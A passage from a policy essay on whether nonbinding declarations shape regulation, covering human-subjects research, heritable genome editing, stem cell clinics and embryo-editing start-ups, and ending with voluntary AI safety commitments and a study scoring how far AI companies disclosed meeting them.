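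The FDA had been unhappy with the declaration since the 2000 revision, which it never adopted. That revision tightened the wording on placebos, allowing them only where no proven treatment existed, and called for participants to have access to the best treatment after a trial. The FDA objected that it had no control over such revisions, which might conflict with American law. Critics, including Public Citizen, replied that the good clinical practice guidelines neither limited placebos in a comparable way nor promised participants treatment afterwards.

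The change shows which parts of the declaration had taken hold in American regulation. Consent and committee review, which had been part of American rules for decades, remained compulsory. The provisions that would have raised drug companies' costs or made some trials harder to run dropped out. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument about treaties, which implies that governments quickly adopt the parts of an agreement that require little of them.

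The decision's effect on patients is harder to judge. The FDA had accepted placebo trials even under the 1989 version, which promised every participant the best proven treatment. Companies still had to obey the law of the country where they worked.

### Abdullahi v. Pfizer

Courts can also give a declaration legal force. The best-known attempt to get a court to do this is a lawsuit that families brought against Pfizer over a drug trial in Nigeria. The case never went to trial, so the court had to assume that the families' allegations were true. Pfizer denied wrongdoing.

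In 1996, during a meningitis epidemic, Pfizer tested an antibiotic called Trovan on children at a hospital in Kano. The children's families alleged that Pfizer's team recruited 200 sick children, gave half of them Trovan, and gave the other half a low dose of an established drug, ceftriaxone, so that Trovan would look better. Eleven children died, five on Trovan and six on ceftriaxone. Others were left blind, deaf, paralyzed or brain-damaged. According to the complaint, nobody told the families that this was an experiment, or that Doctors Without Borders was offering a proven treatment free at the same site.

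Pfizer had a letter of approval in the name of the hospital's ethics committee, dated March 1996. The families alleged that the hospital had no such committee at the time. According to a footnote in the 2009 judgment of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, the trial's lead Nigerian investigator allegedly admitted that his office had created the letter in 1997, when the FDA audited the trial. If so, the need to show ethics approval led someone to forge a document after the trial and did nothing to protect the children.

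The families sued under the Alien Tort Statute, an American law of 1789 that lets foreigners sue over violations of "the law of nations". The Supreme Court had ruled in 2004 that a modern claim must rest on a norm as widely accepted and clearly defined as the eighteenth-century ban on piracy. The trial judge agreed that experiments without consent violated international law, but he dismissed the case because he found no single source that both bound the United States and gave individuals a right to sue.

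By two votes to one, the appeals court reversed that decision in January 2009. Parker held that the trial judge had been wrong to examine each text separately. A nonbinding declaration can become evidence of a binding norm if governments behave over time as though they are obliged to follow it. His argument had three steps:

- **Universality.** The Nuremberg judges had convicted doctors for experiments without consent. More than 160 countries had since accepted a UN treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which bans such experiments in Article 7. The Declaration of Helsinki, European law and the laws of 84 countries pointed the same way.
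- **Specificity.** People might disagree about how to obtain consent from someone who cannot read, but Pfizer had allegedly told the families nothing at all. The court excluded routine or isolated failures by doctors.
- **Mutual concern.** The wrong had to matter between countries as well as within them. Parker cited reports that distrust caused by the Trovan trial had contributed to an eleven-month boycott of polio vaccination in Kano. Polio from Nigeria later spread to twenty countries that had been free of it.

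Judge Richard Wesley dissented, accusing the Second Circuit majority of creating a new norm "out of whole cloth". He thought the court should have asked whether international law forbids private companies, as opposed to governments, to experiment without consent, and he concluded that it did not. He also argued that the Declaration of Helsinki came from a private body and expressed aspirations, that the Nuremberg Code was at best a secondary source, and that three of the majority's eight sources came after the Kano trial.

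Wesley's point about dates is hard to answer, because Pfizer could not have followed a text published after 1996. But the older sources were strong enough to support the majority's view of consent, though perhaps not its view of who could be sued. The declaration was probably not decisive, because without it Parker could still have cited the Nuremberg judgment, the UN treaty and most of the national laws.

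The ruling revived the lawsuit but did not decide whether Pfizer had done anything wrong. The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in 2010, and the families settled in 2011 on undisclosed terms, so no American court ever tested the evidence. Nigerian authorities had brought their own cases, and the law firm McGuireWoods noted press reports of a separate settlement worth about $75 million. In 2013 the Supreme Court sharply restricted lawsuits under the Alien Tort Statute over conduct abroad, which makes a similar case much harder to bring today. The threat of such lawsuits may have led drug companies to keep better consent records for a while, but the case provides no evidence of that.

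### UNESCO's declarations and the Oviedo Convention

UNESCO adopted a declaration on the human genome in 1997, one on genetic data in 2003 and one on bioethics and human rights in 2005. All three depend on governments to put them into practice. For *Negotiating Bioethics* (2013), the political scientist Adèle Langlois investigated whether governments had done so, using documents and interviews with officials, geneticists, ethicists and others, mainly in Kenya and South Africa.

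She found that few people knew about the declarations unless they dealt with UNESCO. Many of the principles appeared in national research guidelines, but both countries had issued guidelines in 2004, before the broadest of the three declarations existed. Ethics committees also lacked money, time and trained members, so even a well-informed government would have struggled to turn general principles into effective review. UNESCO responded with training and help for national committees, which may have done more for research participants than the declarations themselves. Two countries cannot represent nearly two hundred, but the declarations were meant especially to help countries with few bioethics rules of their own.

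The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, chose a binding treaty instead. Its Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997, requires consent for medical treatment and research. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of any descendants. Countries that join must bring their laws into line with the convention and provide penalties for violations.

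About thirty countries have ratified the Oviedo Convention. France did so only in 2011, and Britain and Germany have never signed. Many Germans thought the treaty did too little to protect people who cannot consent to research, while Britain objected to the treaty's ban on creating embryos for research. Italy signed but never completed ratification. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia helped negotiate the treaty and were free to join, but did not. China has never been a party.

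The treaty's influence on national law is easier to trace than that of UNESCO's declarations, as one would expect from a treaty that obliges its members to legislate. Examples include Slovakia's cloning ban and probably the Czech restriction on creating embryos. But the countries with the most advanced embryo research were the most likely to stay out, the same selection problem that von Stein found among signatories of the IMF treaty. Their absence mattered less than one might expect for heritable editing, because Britain and Germany had their own criminal laws against it.

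### China's laws after 2018

A scandal can lead to binding rules within two years, even where a declaration has failed to do so in fifteen. In April 2019, five months after He Jiankui's announcement, a draft of China's new civil code included a clause on research involving human genes and embryos, and a criminal ban followed.

| In force | Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
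| January 2021 | Civil Code, Article 1009 | Research on human genes and embryos must obey the law and must not endanger health, violate ethics or harm the public interest | Names no forbidden procedure |
| March 2021 | Criminal Law, Article 336-1 | Bans implanting an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or animal; up to three years in prison in serious cases, and three to seven in especially serious ones | Does not define "serious"; does not cover editing without implantation |
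| February 2023 | Ethics review measures | Hospitals, universities and research institutes must review research on people | Omits much privately funded research |
| July 2024 | Ethical guidelines on genome editing | No clinical research on heritable editing | Guidelines, not a statute |

Under the criminal law, prosecutors no longer need to show that the person responsible lacked a doctor's qualification, as they did in the He case, so a licensed fertility specialist who repeated the experiment could also go to prison. The 2018 births explain the timing of the ban much better than the 2003 principles, which had existed for more than fifteen years without leading to one. The principles may still have made the ban quicker to draft and easier to agree on.

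Chinese academics had some influence on the details. *Chinese Academics Are Becoming a Force for Good Governance*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by three researchers who worked with some of them, reports that scholars from 16 institutions answered a 32-page draft regulation on genetic research with 40 pages of suggested revisions. The scholars criticised the science ministry's approach as nationalist and punitive, and the final version reflected a number of their changes. But the government ignored bioethicists and lawyers who wanted the 2023 ethics review measures to cover industry and other privately funded research.

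The omission was serious because He Jiankui had paid for his experiment himself. Separate measures that took effect in December 2023 named companies among the organisations responsible for ethics review. But they still rely heavily on each organisation to set up a committee and report risky projects, and a small private company has the least reason to do either.

He Jiankui also provided an early test of supervision. After leaving prison in April 2022, he began promoting a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease in which he had no expertise. The therapy would not have altered patients' descendants, so the new criminal ban did not apply. Issues in Science and Technology reports confusion over which government body should have been supervising him. In February 2023, academics questioned him at a public discussion and he refused to answer. Within 36 hours he stopped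 advertising to patients online. The timing suggests that embarrassment got him to stop before regulation did, though officials may also have pressured him privately. Some of the Chinese participants came under pressure for causing controversy, which is likely to make future critics more cautious.

### The moratorium call and the WHO framework

In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and fourteen others called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable genome editing. Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 appeal on recombinant DNA, was among them. Each government would pledge, without a treaty, to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for perhaps two years, judged the use justified and found broad support among its own people.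 Laboratory research on embryos could continue, as could treatments that did not affect descendants.

Jennifer Doudna argued later that year that moratoria were no longer strong enough and that what was needed was regulation. Kaan and colleagues made several other objections:

- Countries are sovereign, so a pledge without a means of enforcement might be only another political gesture.
- Researchers might move to countries with the weakest rules.
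- A broad ban could discourage useful research in related areas by adding paperwork and stigma.
- A moratorium is by definition temporary, so its authors must say what would end it.

Lander and his co-signatories had anticipated the last two objections by exempting laboratory research and proposing a fixed term. The Cline case showed that researchers may move abroad, but national laws carry the same risk, and nobody treats it as a reason to have no laws. The first objection has held up best, because governments never made the joint pledge. In 2025 several professional and industry bodies called for a new moratorium, this time lasting ten years.

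Kaan and colleagues were also wary of legislation. They feared that early laws would lock in an immature consensus, and that a treaty could be obsolete by the time countries ratified it. They preferred a consensus among scientists and others in the field that would change with the evidence, backed by indirect pressure. Their examples included good clinical practice and the medical editors' recommendations. The editors' recommendations are much weaker, because authors rejected by one journal can usually publish in another.

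The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee in December 2018, which advised within months that any clinical use of heritable genome editing would be irresponsible for the time being. In July 2019 the WHO's director-general asked regulators in all countries not to allow it. Russia's health ministry endorsed this position in response to Denis Rebrikov's plans. This is one of the few cases in which a government's decision about a particular scientist can be traced to a nonbinding international text, although the ministry might well have refused permission anyway.

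The WHO committee published its governance framework and recommendations in July 2021. It listed the bodies that could control gene editing in each country, including legislatures, funders and journals, and tested the framework on hypothetical cases, such as a clinic selling an unproven procedure abroad. It also recommended an international registry of studies and a confidential way to report research that might be illegal, unethical or unsafe. A confidential reporting system would have given the people who knew of He Jiankui's plans somewhere to report them. But WHO cannot inspect laboratories or punish anyone, and a registry mostly records work that researchers choose to disclose.

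### South Africa's guidelines and the position in 2026

A nonbinding text can also loosen a rule, or seem to. In May 2024 South Africa issued new ethics guidelines for health research, with a section that set conditions for research on heritable genome editing. These included a strong medical justification, informed consent, strict ethical oversight and compliance with the law. Few people abroad noticed until that autumn, when Baylis and others argued that South Africa had become the first country to explicitly permit heritable genome editing.

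South Africa's National Health Act of 2004 forbids manipulating the genetic material of human embryos "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being". Some lawyers think that phrase limits the ban to cloning, while others think the Act bans genetic manipulation of embryos for any purpose. In November 2024 the National Health Research Ethics Council confirmed that heritable editing remained illegal.

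Guidelines cannot repeal an act of parliament, so on the council's reading the new section described conditions for something that remained illegal. The section could still affect practice, because local ethics committees work from the guidelines every day and seldom have reason to interpret statutes. A researcher could present the conditions to a committee as requirements to meet, much as He Jiankui had used the American criteria of 2017. Nobody is known to have tried this in South Africa.

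As of December 2026, there is no worldwide treaty on heritable editing, and no government is known to have authorised a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A 2020 survey by Baylis and colleagues found that more than seventy countries prohibited heritable editing and none explicitly permitted it. Many other countries had ambiguous rules or none. China now has a specific criminal ban, which it lacked in 2018. Most of the other prohibitions, like those of Britain and Germany, are older than the summit statements, so the statements cannot have caused them.

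### Declarations that put off laws

Soft law can also lead away from hard law, if scientists or governments issue a declaration to show that the problem is under control. The examples so far leave out this possibility. Frahm and Doezema (2019), in *Are scientists’ reactions to ‘CRISPR babies’ about ethics or self-governance?*, suspected something like this in the response to He Jiankui. They asked who had decided what the international norms were when leading scientists condemned him for flouting them, and argued that scientists should not define the ethics of editing human life alone.

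The recombinant DNA story gives some support to the suspicion that scientists use declarations to avoid legislation. Fear of legislation helped produce the agreement at Asilomar, and no federal statute followed. But researchers still had to follow the NIH rules. A declaration that replaces a law without any enforceable rules to back it is more worrying.

The UN cloning declaration gave diplomats a way to end the treaty talks without admitting failure, and no treaty has followed. But the talks had already deadlocked over research cloning, so there might have been no treaty even if the General Assembly had adopted nothing.

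It is also hard to head off legislation with a declaration. The first summit on human gene editing ended on 3 December 2015 with a statement that left open the possibility of clinical use once certain conditions were met. About two weeks later, the US Congress passed a spending law that barred the FDA from considering any trial involving an intentionally edited embryo. Congress renewed the ban in the years that followed, while scientific committees continued to discuss how such trials might one day proceed.

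## Clinics and companies outside the reach of funders and journals

Funders and journals have power only over people who want grants or publications. A doctor who sells treatments directly to patients needs neither, and a start-up can run on private investment without publishing anything. Both must still obey local law, but a declaration can influence them only through conscience, reputation or legislation.

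### Stem cell clinics

Since the 2000s, clinics in many countries have sold stem cell injections for arthritis, spinal injuries, lung disease, autism and many other conditions. A typical American clinic removes some of the patient's fat by liposuction, separates out a mixture of cells and injects the cells back the same day. For most of these uses, nobody has completed the trials that would show whether the injections work.

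In December 2008, the International Society for Stem Cell Research published guidelines condemning this trade. It objected to giving unproven treatments to large numbers of patients outside clinical trials, especially for a fee. Doctors who favoured the treatments formed a rival body, the International Cellular Medicine Society, which issued its own guidelines and offered to accredit clinics. Because anyone can write soft law, a patient comparing the two societies would have struggled to tell which one spoke for most scientists.

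In 2016 Leigh Turner, a bioethicist, and Paul Knoepfler, a stem cell biologist, published a national count of businesses that advertised stem cell treatments to Americans. They searched the web for these businesses and recorded from each website where the clinics were, which cells they used and which diseases they claimed to treat. They found 351 businesses with 570 clinics. Turner later found 432 businesses with 716 clinics in 2018, and 1,480 with 2,754 in 2021.

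These counts of advertisers are a poor measure of how many patients the clinics treated. More thorough later searches may also have exaggerated the growth, but they probably don't fully explain a nearly fivefold rise in five years, which came long after the society's guidelines. The guidelines may have kept some university hospitals out of the trade, because their doctors depend on the good opinion of other scientists, but those doctors were also the least likely to enter it.

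Binding rules did not do much better while nobody enforced them. The FDA regulates such cells as drugs if a clinic processes them more than minimally or uses them for a function they did not have in their original place in the body. It explained this in guidance in November 2017 but gave most clinics three years to comply, then extended the period to the end of May 2021. Turner's last count came just before that deadline, so it does not cover what happened afterwards.

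The FDA acted against some clinics. In 2015, three women lost much of their sight after a Florida clinic injected cells from their own fat into both eyes. Each had paid $5,000, and two had found the clinic's supposed study on ClinicalTrials.gov. The government sued in 2018, and in June 2019 a judge ordered the company to stop selling the fat-cell treatment. A California business won a similar case in 2022 but lost on appeal in September 2024. Lawsuits could stop the companies they named, but each took years. Some clinics bought ready-made products derived from umbilical cord blood, and in 2018 health officials traced serious infections in at least twelve patients to one supplier of these products.

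Contrary to the society's guidelines, a Florida law in force since July 2025 lets doctors treat orthopaedic problems, pain and wounds with certain stem cell therapies that the FDA has not approved.

### Mitochondrial replacement in Mexico and Britain

Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in that DNA can cause fatal disease. In mitochondrial replacement, an embryologist moves the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg, before or just after fertilisation, into a donor egg whose nucleus has been removed. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children.

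John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, used the method for a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a disease of the nervous system. The FDA had claimed authority over such procedures since 2001, and Zhang did not have its permission. His team made the embryo in New York and transferred it in Mexico, and a boy was born in April 2016. Zhang told *New Scientist* that there were "no rules" in Mexico, but two scholars later argued that the transfer had broken Mexican health regulations.

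Martin Cline had also gone abroad to treat patients before his own institution approved, and he lost grants as a result, but Zhang had no federal grants to lose. The respected journal *Reproductive BioMedicine Online* published Zhang's case in 2017. That August, the FDA wrote to Zhang objecting to the export of the embryo and to his clinic's continued advertising of the technique, but the letter imposed no fine.

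Britain took much longer. Parliament legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015, although UNESCO's 1997 declaration lists germline interventions among practices that could be contrary to human dignity. The HFEA licensed a Newcastle clinic in 2017 and has to approve each patient. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that seven of the 22 women it had treated had given birth to eight babies. All eight were healthy at the time, and doctors are following their development.

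The licensed programme has produced evidence that Zhang's case could not. The boy's parents declined further testing of his mitochondria unless he needed it medically, so researchers may never learn whether his mother's faulty mitochondria increase as he grows, which is one of the most useful questions. British doctors cannot force parents to take part in follow-up either, but they planned it from the start and have more children to study. They also work under a statute that makes unlicensed treatment a crime, and no declaration had a comparable effect in New York or Mexico.

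### The embryo-editing companies

Unlike Zhang's clinic, which already treated infertility when it took up a new technique, the companies that appeared in 2025 had embryo editing as their main purpose. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* and Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, both from April 2026, give the fullest accounts of these companies.

| Company | When its plans became public | Money | Stated plan | Last known position |
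|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio, California | By June 2025 | Ran out | Embryo editing, with a possible trial in Honduras | Inactive since late 2025 |
| Manhattan Genomics, New York | August 2025 | Returned to investors | Preventing inherited disease | Stopped work at the end of 2025 |
| Preventive, San Francisco | October 2025 | About $30 million | Research into whether editing is safe enough to use | No announced pregnancy |
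| Origin Genomics, New York | March 2026 | No sum given at launch | Research only, in the United States | Testing its methods on cells in September 2026 |

Bootstrap Bio was the least cautious. Bloomberg reported that the company shared plans with investors that included human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. On its website, the company asked why only the tall should have access to "tall genes" and only the smart to "smart genes". Chase Denecke, its chief executive, told WIRED that the company had some promising laboratory results but could not interest enough investors to keep going.

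Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, founded Manhattan Genomics with Eriona Hysolli, a former head of biology at a company trying to revive extinct animals. Tie told NPR (2025) that the company wanted to work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". The company lasted about four months. Hysolli blamed the founders' split on a separate company with the same name that Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands. Tie said Hysolli had known about it from the beginning. Neither founder attributed the closure to scientific opposition or the law.

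Preventive has more money and better-known supporters. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, trained in Jennifer Doudna's laboratory. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. Piquard (2026), in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*, quotes Harrington's condition for going ahead: "If proven to be safe".

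Accounts differ on how far Preventive has gone. Katherine Long, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that the company's executives had privately spoken of a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. Harrington calls this inaccurate and says there will be no baby until preclinical research shows that the method is safe. He Jiankui gave a similar public assurance in January 2017, so Harrington's promise is not enough to resolve the dispute. But Preventive has announced its aim, which makes a secret experiment harder.

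Tie's second company, Origin Genomics, said at its launch that it would work only in the United States, under independent ethics review, and was "solely focused on research". In the same statement, it said it intended to offer mitochondrial replacement if new laws allowed it. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that opposes heritable editing, reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie sees state "Right to Try" laws as a way round the federal restrictions. These laws give patients access to some treatments the FDA has not approved. A state cannot waive federal drug law, so the plan would probably depend on the FDA choosing not to intervene, as it did for years with most stem cell clinics.

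### A moratorium call and new embryo research

On 27 May 2025 three organisations representing the gene therapy field, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They had a commercial reason as well as an ethical one. Their members develop treatments whose genetic changes are not inherited, and a sick edited child could damage public trust in all gene therapy.

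The call went further than most declarations by proposing penalties. It recommended stronger legal bans, no academic or financial rewards for researchers who did unsanctioned work, and restrictions on their access to equipment and materials. These restrictions could affect even a privately funded company, because it still has to buy reagents. But the same reagents are used in ordinary research, so a supplier would need to know what a customer planned to do with them. No supplier is known to have refused to sell to any of the four companies.

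Manhattan Genomics, Preventive and Origin Genomics all announced themselves within ten months of the call, so it did not deter their founders. It may have deterred others who never announced anything, but there is no way to count them.

In November 2025 the three bodies repeated their position, citing news of commercial efforts. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* asked regulators, funders, journal editors and scientific societies to "deny legitimacy and recognition" to anyone pursuing heritable editing outside established ethical and legal frameworks. In April 2026 the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, hosted Tie in a public debate with a Harvard law professor. That September the journal *Trends in Genetics* published an opinion piece by Tie, which put heritable editing under intense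 scrutiny again, according to Roberts (2026) in *The Scientist*. Neither form of recognition clearly went against the request, since Tie's company says it follows the law and she has not carried out heritable editing.

Laboratory research also revived the argument in June 2026, when Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University released the base-editing study described earlier. The team changed a gene that affects cholesterol and another that controls fetal haemoglobin, sometimes both in the same embryo. In 2020 the team had tried to repair a blindness gene with the original CRISPR tool, but the repair failed in about half the embryos, sometimes destroying a whole chromosome. Zimmer (2026) reported that base editing caused none of this extensive damage.

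The results were still far from good enough for a pregnancy. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, most of the edited embryos were mosaics, meaning their cells did not all carry the same DNA. Embryos stopped developing when the researchers delivered the editor as RNA and survived only when they delivered it as a protein. Egli called clinical use premature and thought the toxicity was a reason not to edit embryos without a medical need.

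Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories, and that the Columbia team might have broken it. If such an agreement existed, it was stricter than the written declarations, since the 2015 summit statement had permitted embryo editing in the laboratory. Teams in Oregon and at Columbia had also done such work before. Egli said the Columbia work passed ethics review.

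The ban on federal money for such research also means that NIH cannot restrain a laboratory like Egli's by withdrawing a grant. Foundations, foreign institutes and the company Genomic Prediction paid for the Columbia experiments. Nucleus Genomics, which sells embryo screening and describes itself as a way to bring such technology into clinics, will support the next stage.

A few weeks later *Nature* published base-editing work by Kathy Niakan's laboratory. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos* points out that this team had a different aim. It disabled a gene called NANOG to find out what the gene does, which left the embryos unable to become babies. News reports still treated both studies as signs that edited children might soon be safe. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*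 (2026), Knoepfler, who had helped count the stem cell clinics, responded to the Columbia study by calling for a temporary moratorium.

### What has held the companies back

The most effective legal obstacle in the United States is a spending provision that Congress first passed in December 2015. Undark describes it as a rider of roughly 100 words, called the Aderholt Amendment after the congressman who introduced it. A company normally applies to the FDA before a trial and may begin after thirty days unless the agency objects. Under the rider, any application that involves an intentionally edited embryo counts as never received, so the thirty days never start. Privately funded editing in the laboratory remains legal, which is why the companies could open laboratories.

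The summit statements contributed little to the rider. A House committee was considering the wording in the summer of 2015, soon after Junjiu Huang's team published the first embryo-editing study and months before the first summit met. Many members of Congress also objected to embryo research for religious reasons unrelated to the scientists' concerns about safety. The rider lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it. A House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill in 2019, but the full committee put it back within weeks. Manhattan Genomics said it was campaigning to revise the rider.

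Patent licences are a second obstacle, and scientists' declarations may deserve more credit for this one. The Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard licenses base editing and prime editing, a related method that can rewrite short stretches of DNA. Its spokesperson told Undark that its written licences for CRISPR technologies "prohibit any use for human germline modification". A company that broke this term could lose the right to use the tools and be sued, even without a new law. Nonprofit institutions do not need a written licence for internal research, so the term would not have stopped the Columbia experiments.

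Three of the eighteen scientists and ethicists who called for the 2019 moratorium, Eric Lander, Feng Zhang and David Liu, worked at the Broad. They may have held the same view in both roles, in which case the Broad would have restricted its licences even if nobody had issued a declaration. The overlap therefore doesn't show that a declaration led to the licence terms. No company has said that the terms made it abandon a plan.

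One of the two closures was due to a lack of money, according to the founder. Part of the problem may be that few people need embryo editing to avoid disease. Most couples at risk can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so editing would mainly help those whose embryos would all inherit the disorder. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year fit that description, and even that figure was probably too high.

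In a talk near Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of the biotech company Nucleostream, showed a slide describing germline modification as "only for enhancement". A business that sold taller or cleverer babies might have far more customers than one that prevented disease, but many genes affect such traits, and Egli thinks a single embryo could take perhaps five edits at most.

Disapproval may also have deterred investors from backing Bootstrap Bio, though Denecke did not say why they declined. Even if it did, it did not keep private money out of the field, because Preventive raised its $30 million after the moratorium call. A wealthy founder like He Jiankui can also do without investors.

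Technical limits restrain everyone, whatever they think of declarations. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing. If the embryo is a mosaic, the tested cells may carry the right edit while others carry a harmful one, and nobody can tell before the pregnancy starts. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who studied embryo editing in Oregon before joining a biotech company, thinks a well-funded group could solve this for particular diseases in a few years. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, estimated in June 2025 that the technique was three to five years from clinical use. Even on the optimistic estimates, none of the four companies had a method by December 2026 that it could have used responsibly.

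Declarations probably matter most through their effect on reputation. Preventive and Origin Genomics both say they will work on serious disease, put safety first and submit to oversight, much the same conditions scientific committees have set since 2015. They have practical reasons to say so. Amato and one of the inventors of prime editing advise Preventive, and people of their standing would be unlikely to support a company that openly violated the declarations. The declarations gave these advisers and investors a standard for judging the company. However, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Why gene-editing babies is moral and certain to happen*, Tie told an interviewer that the technology was not ready for enhancement but would not rule it out for ever.

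This evidence does not show that declarations have kept the companies from starting a pregnancy. The rider and the state of the science would be enough to explain why they have not. The declarations may account for some of the licence terms and much of the language the companies use to describe their limits. Their influence would be easier to test if the technique improved and Congress let the rider lapse, because the companies would then have to decide whether a scientific body's objections mattered to them.

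### Permissive countries

Companies do not have to wait for Congress, because they can work abroad. Denecke said that Bootstrap Bio was considering gene-editing trials in adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated business zone in Honduras. According to Long, Preventive has looked at working in the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. Berry told the Berkeley audience that a well-funded team could "probably get this done" abroad in 12 to 24 months. The three gene therapy bodies have estimated that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade. The two estimates are compatible because producing a baby takes much less time than learning whether the procedure was safe.

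Moving abroad would weaken most of the legal restraints. The FDA objected when Zhang exported an embryo from New York, but it would have fewer grounds to object if a company created, edited and transferred the embryo in another country. Patents apply only where a government has granted them, so licence terms might also be harder to enforce. The company would still need skilled embryologists and a clinic willing to be associated with the result. Long could not establish whether Preventive planned to treat American patients in the Emirates or only to do research there.

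## What AI companies promised and what they did

Like the embryo-editing start-ups, the companies that build the most capable AI models don't need research grants or journals. Since 2023 they have promised to test their models for dangers, protect them from theft, publish what they find and, in some circumstances, stop work. They made some of these promises to governments and adopted others on their own. Parts of these promises have since become law, and in 2026 two of the leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, paused some of their work.

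### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Some of the companies' promises are precise. They promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them would have the whole system. This included "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it", which an inspector could check against a list of staff. Other promises are so vague that it is hard to say what would count as breaking them. For example, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to protecting children.

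The July text was also narrow. It applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. Read literally, it did not require a company to test a new model that was only as powerful as GPT-4. In September the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model. The companies were to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

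A stronger promise followed in May 2024, when sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework and set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. However, each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

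Some companies already had such frameworks. A typical one names a dangerous ability, such as hacking, defines one or more levels of it, and lists the safeguards required before a model at each level is used. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. OpenAI will not release a model with a "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, top management can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so much depends on the judgment of people who also want to release the model.

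### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on those commitments. The researchers drew 30 indicators from the wording of the commitments and gave each of the 16 companies a 1 or a 0 on every indicator. A company earned a 1 only if its own published documents, gathered up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76%), then settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement.

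The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Many companies scored full marks because they made no such products; the eight that did averaged 84% |
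| Publish reports on models | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Two showed that they had empowered trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Two had agreements to share non-public information with the US government |
| Red-team models (attack them to find flaws) | 35% | Two covered every risk on the White House list |
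| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | None showed that it had helped citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The two figures for model weights differ because the study scores Palantir inconsistently. The text lists it among eleven companies that scored zero, which makes the average 17%, but the detailed table shows it with full marks, which makes the average 23%. The overall average is about 53% either way.

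All these scores measure disclosure, so a company that protected its model weights well but didn't say so would score zero, the same as a company that left them unprotected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Silence about security may be sensible, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. The low score for protecting weights is therefore weak evidence that companies left them exposed. But each indicator for protecting weights was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

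The commitment to publish reports is a fairer test, because a company that publishes nothing has failed to meet it. The White House text said the reports should include the safety evaluations a company had conducted. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI received credit for including them. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, but they would surely have done that anyway to attract customers.

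Companies also claimed credit that the researchers did not give them. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report software flaws but did not specify that the program covered its AI systems.

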